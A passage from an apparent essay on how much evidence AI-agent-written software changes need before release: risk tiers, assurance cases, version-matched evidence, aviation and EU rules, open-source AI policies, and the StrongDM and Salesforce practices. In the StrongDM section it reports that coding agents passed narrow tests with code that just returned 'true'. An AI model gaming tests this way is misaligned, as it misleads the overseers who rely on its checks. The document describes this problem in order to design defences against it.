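It may be easier to reduce the cost of a failure. Releasing the change to 1% of users first might cut that cost from $50,000 to $500, and the second check would no longer pay for itself. This works only if the fault shows up during the trial and somebody can undo the harm.

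Average costs are a poor guide when a failure could kill someone or bankrupt the company, because savings on other patches can't make up for such a failure.

### Sorting changes by risk

Few teams will do this sum for every patch. They can instead sort changes into tiers and decide in advance what evidence each tier needs. One workable scheme looks like this:

| Worst plausible failure | Example | Evidence before full release |
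|---|---|---|
| An annoyance that takes minutes to undo | Text on a help page | The project's tests, and a requester who has read the patch |
| Lost sales or a day of repairs | A shop's search page | The above, plus a second person who runs the code, and a staged release |
| Lost money, lost data or a security breach | Payments, logins, changes to stored records | The above, plus tests by someone other than the agent, review by the engineer who owns that code, and a written argument that the change is safe |
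| Injury or death | Flight controls | Whatever the industry's safety standard requires |

The size of a patch is a poor way to choose its tier. The small edit to a date format that affected billing would look like first-tier work. A rule that sends every patch in the billing folder to the third tier would miss it, because the date code is in another folder. The team also has to search for other code that uses the changed code. If nobody can tell what depends on that code, the patch belongs in a higher tier.

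The agent that wrote the patch shouldn't choose the tier on its own. If it missed that the billing code reads the date, it will also underestimate the risk.

### An assurance case for a payment change

The written argument in the third tier can be an assurance case, which starts from a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

For example, an online shop might send each payment request to an outside payment company. Sometimes no reply comes and the order fails, so the owner asks an agent to make the shop try again. If the first request went through and only the reply was lost, a second request would charge the customer twice. The agent's patch gives each order a reference number and sends it with every attempt, so the payment company can recognise a repeat.

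The main claim is that this version is safe to release to all customers, because it retries lost payments without charging anyone twice or disturbing other payments. The case for it might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A retry never charges a customer twice | A test that loses replies at random finds no double charge in 10,000 trial orders | The payment company's live system handles repeats as its test system does |
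| Other payments work as before | For 5,000 recorded orders, the old and new versions send the same requests apart from the reference number | The recorded orders include every payment method the shop accepts |
| The new code doesn't expose card details | A search of the logs finds none of the card numbers used in the trials | The new code writes customer data nowhere else |
| Staff can limit the damage if something goes wrong | In a rehearsal, they switched off retries in two minutes | Somebody notices a double charge soon after it happens |

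Writing the assumptions down helps other people look for a defeater, a fact that would break the argument even though all the evidence is genuine. For example, the payment company may delete reference numbers after 24 hours. If the shop's server crashes on Friday evening and resends its unfinished requests on Monday, some customers will pay twice. None of the 10,000 trial orders could reveal this, because each took only a few seconds.

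An agent can draft such a case in a minute, but it may leave out the same facts it overlooked when writing the code, so someone who knows the payment company's rules should look for defeaters. The finished table can also look more thorough than it is, because it doesn't show whether a fifth sub-claim is missing.

Once somebody finds this defeater, the agent makes a simple repair by adding a rule that stops retrying after an hour. But this creates a new version of the code, and all the evidence in the table is about the old one.

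### Evidence for the version that ships

A last-minute edit can undo much of the benefit of earlier checks. Suppose two independent checks have brought the chance of a defect down to 4.0%, and then someone makes a small correction that has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault. If nobody repeats the checks, the released version has about an 8.8% chance of being defective, more than twice the chance before the correction.

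Evidence can go out of date even when the patch doesn't change. One patch may rename a function while another adds a new call to the old name. Each passes its tests alone, but the program crashes once a maintainer merges both. The final tests therefore have to run on the merged version.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes strict rules for matching evidence to versions. Each piece of evidence carries a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact files it concerns, so changing a single character produces a different digest. The evidence also records which requirements and policy were in force. A gate accepts the evidence only if the digest, requirements and policy all match, and the system checks again immediately before merging or releasing the change, in case something changed after approval.

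Even a current test may be irrelevant to the claim it is used to support. In Koch's scheme, each source of evidence may support only certain kinds of claim. For example, a unit test can't show that a person with authority approved the change, and a list of a program's components can't show that the program meets its requirements. A passing test also can't cancel out a failing one for the same claim. If the team decides to release anyway, it must record "waived" instead of "pass", and nobody may relax the criteria halfway through.

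Each piece of evidence also comes with a list of what would make it out of date, such as a new compiler, model or policy. If the payment company changes how it handles repeats, the shop has to rerun its double-charge test, even though its own code hasn't changed. The search for card numbers in the logs may still be valid. When nobody knows what a piece of evidence depends on, the team has to recheck more.

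Koch also grades how independent checks are. In the lowest class, an agent checks its own work in the same session. The next class uses a fresh session, and the one after that uses a separate reviewer with protected tests. The two highest classes require somebody who can't alter the code or the criteria and, where the rules call for it, a separate qualified person, team or organisation. Using a different model or prompt isn't enough to reach either class.

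These rules are sensible, but nobody has shown that they reduce defects. Koch's tests show only that software can apply them consistently. The rules also don't protect against wrong requirements, so every digest could match even though the till wrongly rounds prices up.

Signed build records cover a different step, between the approved source code and the program that users receive. Under SLSA, a widely used standard, these records identify the finished file, the system that built it, the build settings and the components that went in. A signature makes tampering detectable. The shop can use such a record to confirm that the program on its server came from the commit it tested. The record doesn't show that the code is correct, so a program that charged every customer twice could still have a valid one.

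### What regulators require

Aviation has the most developed system of tiers. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers first decide how serious a failure would be. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five categories, from "catastrophic" to "no effect", which correspond to Levels A to E. According to the engineering company Ansys, Level A has the most objectives to meet and Level E has none. Someone who did not produce the item must check certain objectives, which is stricter than asking the same agent to recheck its work.

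The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, tells developers to satisfy every objective for their level and to produce the records that show they did. The European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, closely matches it. The standard, DO-178C, leaves much of its reasoning implicit, so a report for the FAA set out the assurance case that it contains or implies.

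DO-178C also requires evidence that a tool is reliable, called qualification, if the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. A companion standard, DO-330, gives the details. A coding agent that writes flight software doesn't need qualification if every line then goes through the normal checks, but an AI reviewer that replaces a required human review does. Few catch rates for AI reviewers have been published, so it is hard to see how anyone would qualify one today.

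The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to a much wider range of products, including apps, smartwatches and baby monitors. Its duties fall on the manufacturer, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident.

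The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to list their products' components, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and carry out effective and regular security tests and reviews, according to the text on cyberresilienceact.eu. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* adds that some products that are particularly important to security may need an outside assessment before sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

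According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the main duties generally apply to products already on sale by then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. A large rewrite by an agent might count as a substantial modification. The reporting duties cover older products too, even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

A company can send an early warning about code it barely understands, but repairing that code quickly is harder. The AAIF, an industry group, describes a team at A Place for Mom that merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months on a platform built with agents from the start. Austin Brown, an engineer there, calls the result "comprehension debt" because engineers finish in hours what used to take days, but may not know the code well enough to debug it in the middle of the night.

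### What open-source projects require

Volunteer projects are short of reviewers, and their AI policies reflect this shortage. LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers, requires a contribution to be worth more than the time it takes to review. Contributors must read everything an AI wrote for them before asking for a review, be able to answer questions about it, and label substantial AI-generated content. The project bans agents that act in its spaces without a person's approval. As an example of strong evidence, its policy gives a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's behaviour.

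*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, also requires a person to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. That person, not the agent, must add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's right to submit code.

An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug must note the exact commit, try to write a reproducer (a small program that makes the bug appear), and state what it couldn't build or test. This is a good rule because maintainers can rerun a reproducer themselves and see which checks are still missing.

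The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* warns contributors to expect more scrutiny when a tool generated more of their patch. Basing scrutiny on the amount of generated code is easier than basing it on potential harm, but it can draw reviewers' attention to the wrong code. Two handwritten lines in the code that protects memory may do more harm than a long, generated test file.

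Until October 2026, the kernel also asked contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle had the tag, while one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. If 90% of the changes were also AI-assisted, then about 89% of the untagged changes were AI-assisted, and reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

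The kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the tag. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people can still learn the project's expectations from a rule, even if some ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that he expects contributors to understand their code, whatever tools they use. The guidelines on generated content remain in force, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

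Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that the NetBSD operating system project bans AI-generated code altogether. Such a ban is hard to enforce if contributors don't admit to using AI.

Under DO-178C, how much evidence a change needs depends on the harm a failure could cause. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it depends on the kind of product and its security risks. The Linux kernel and LLVM projects mostly leave the decision to maintainers. None of them sets a minimum share of defects to catch or a maximum share of defective changes, so a team that follows the rules still has to decide how much risk to accept.

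### StrongDM: nobody reads the code

StrongDM, which sells software that controls staff access to company systems, has a team in which people may neither write nor review code. McCarthy (2026), who co-founded the team, explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* how it decides whether the agents' code is good enough.

Ordinary tests weren't enough, because the agents learned early on to pass narrow tests with code that just returned "true". The team therefore writes "scenarios", descriptions of what a user tries to do from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase so the coding agents can't tailor their code to them. A language model then judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

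The team has also built working copies of services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. This is a strength because many payment or login faults appear only when another company's system malfunctions.

The approach assumes that the scenarios cover what matters, the model judges them correctly, and the copies behave like the originals. If an agent misunderstands how Okta reports a cancelled account, it may build the same mistake into both the product and the copy of Okta, and every scenario will pass. As with hidden tests, revising the code to pass the scenarios also weakens them as evidence.

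An average satisfaction score can also hide a serious fault. With 1,000 scenarios, a score of 99% could mean that ten fail every time, and one of those failures might allow a former employee to log in.

There is little outside evidence that the method works. Willison saw a demonstration, which shows that the system can produce working software, but neither the demonstration nor McCarthy's account gives a defect rate. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, the tests or the copied services, so it is hard to trace responsibility for a failure. The AAIF also reports that HumanLayer, another company, thinks software will need human inspection until agents have much better ways of checking it.

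### Salesforce: a row for every requirement

A team at Salesforce focuses on the stage before the agent writes any code. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey wants to stop an agent from misreading an unclear request and basing all its work on that mistake.

The agent must first write a specification that lists the success criteria, its assumptions and any open questions. It checks the repository to answer questions of fact, such as whether a suitable function already exists, and refers questions of judgement to a person. It then writes tests for the criteria, confirms that they fail for the expected reason, and writes the code.

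A "Compliance Matrix" links each success criterion to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. This would probably have caught the missing database column in the Navidrome patch, because the row for that requirement would have had no code or test. Several agents then review the result, and the agent that makes the final decision may turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse.

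Pandey describes a trial on a small feature for an app designer, a button that disconnects a piece of text from its data source. The only question that reached a person was whether disconnecting should clear the whole text or keep its fixed part. The team chose to clear it all, which contradicted an assumption in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the success criteria and tests before any more coding. Finding that contradiction early is better evidence for the method than the 4,500 passing tests Pandey also reports, most of which probably had nothing to do with the button.

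The matrix covers only the criteria on the list, and a full row can still refer to a weak test, such as the Django test that tried only the word "yes". The method also relies on the agent recognising which questions need a person to answer. For example, an agent that is confident the till should round up will not report rounding as an open question.

The public evidence is Pandey's own account of this feature and a second task that needed no human help. It includes no count of faults found after release and no comparison with the team's usual process. Salesforce and StrongDM could each plant 100 known faults, run their own checks and publish how many the checks missed. A team considering either method could then replace the invented 75% catch rate with a measured one.
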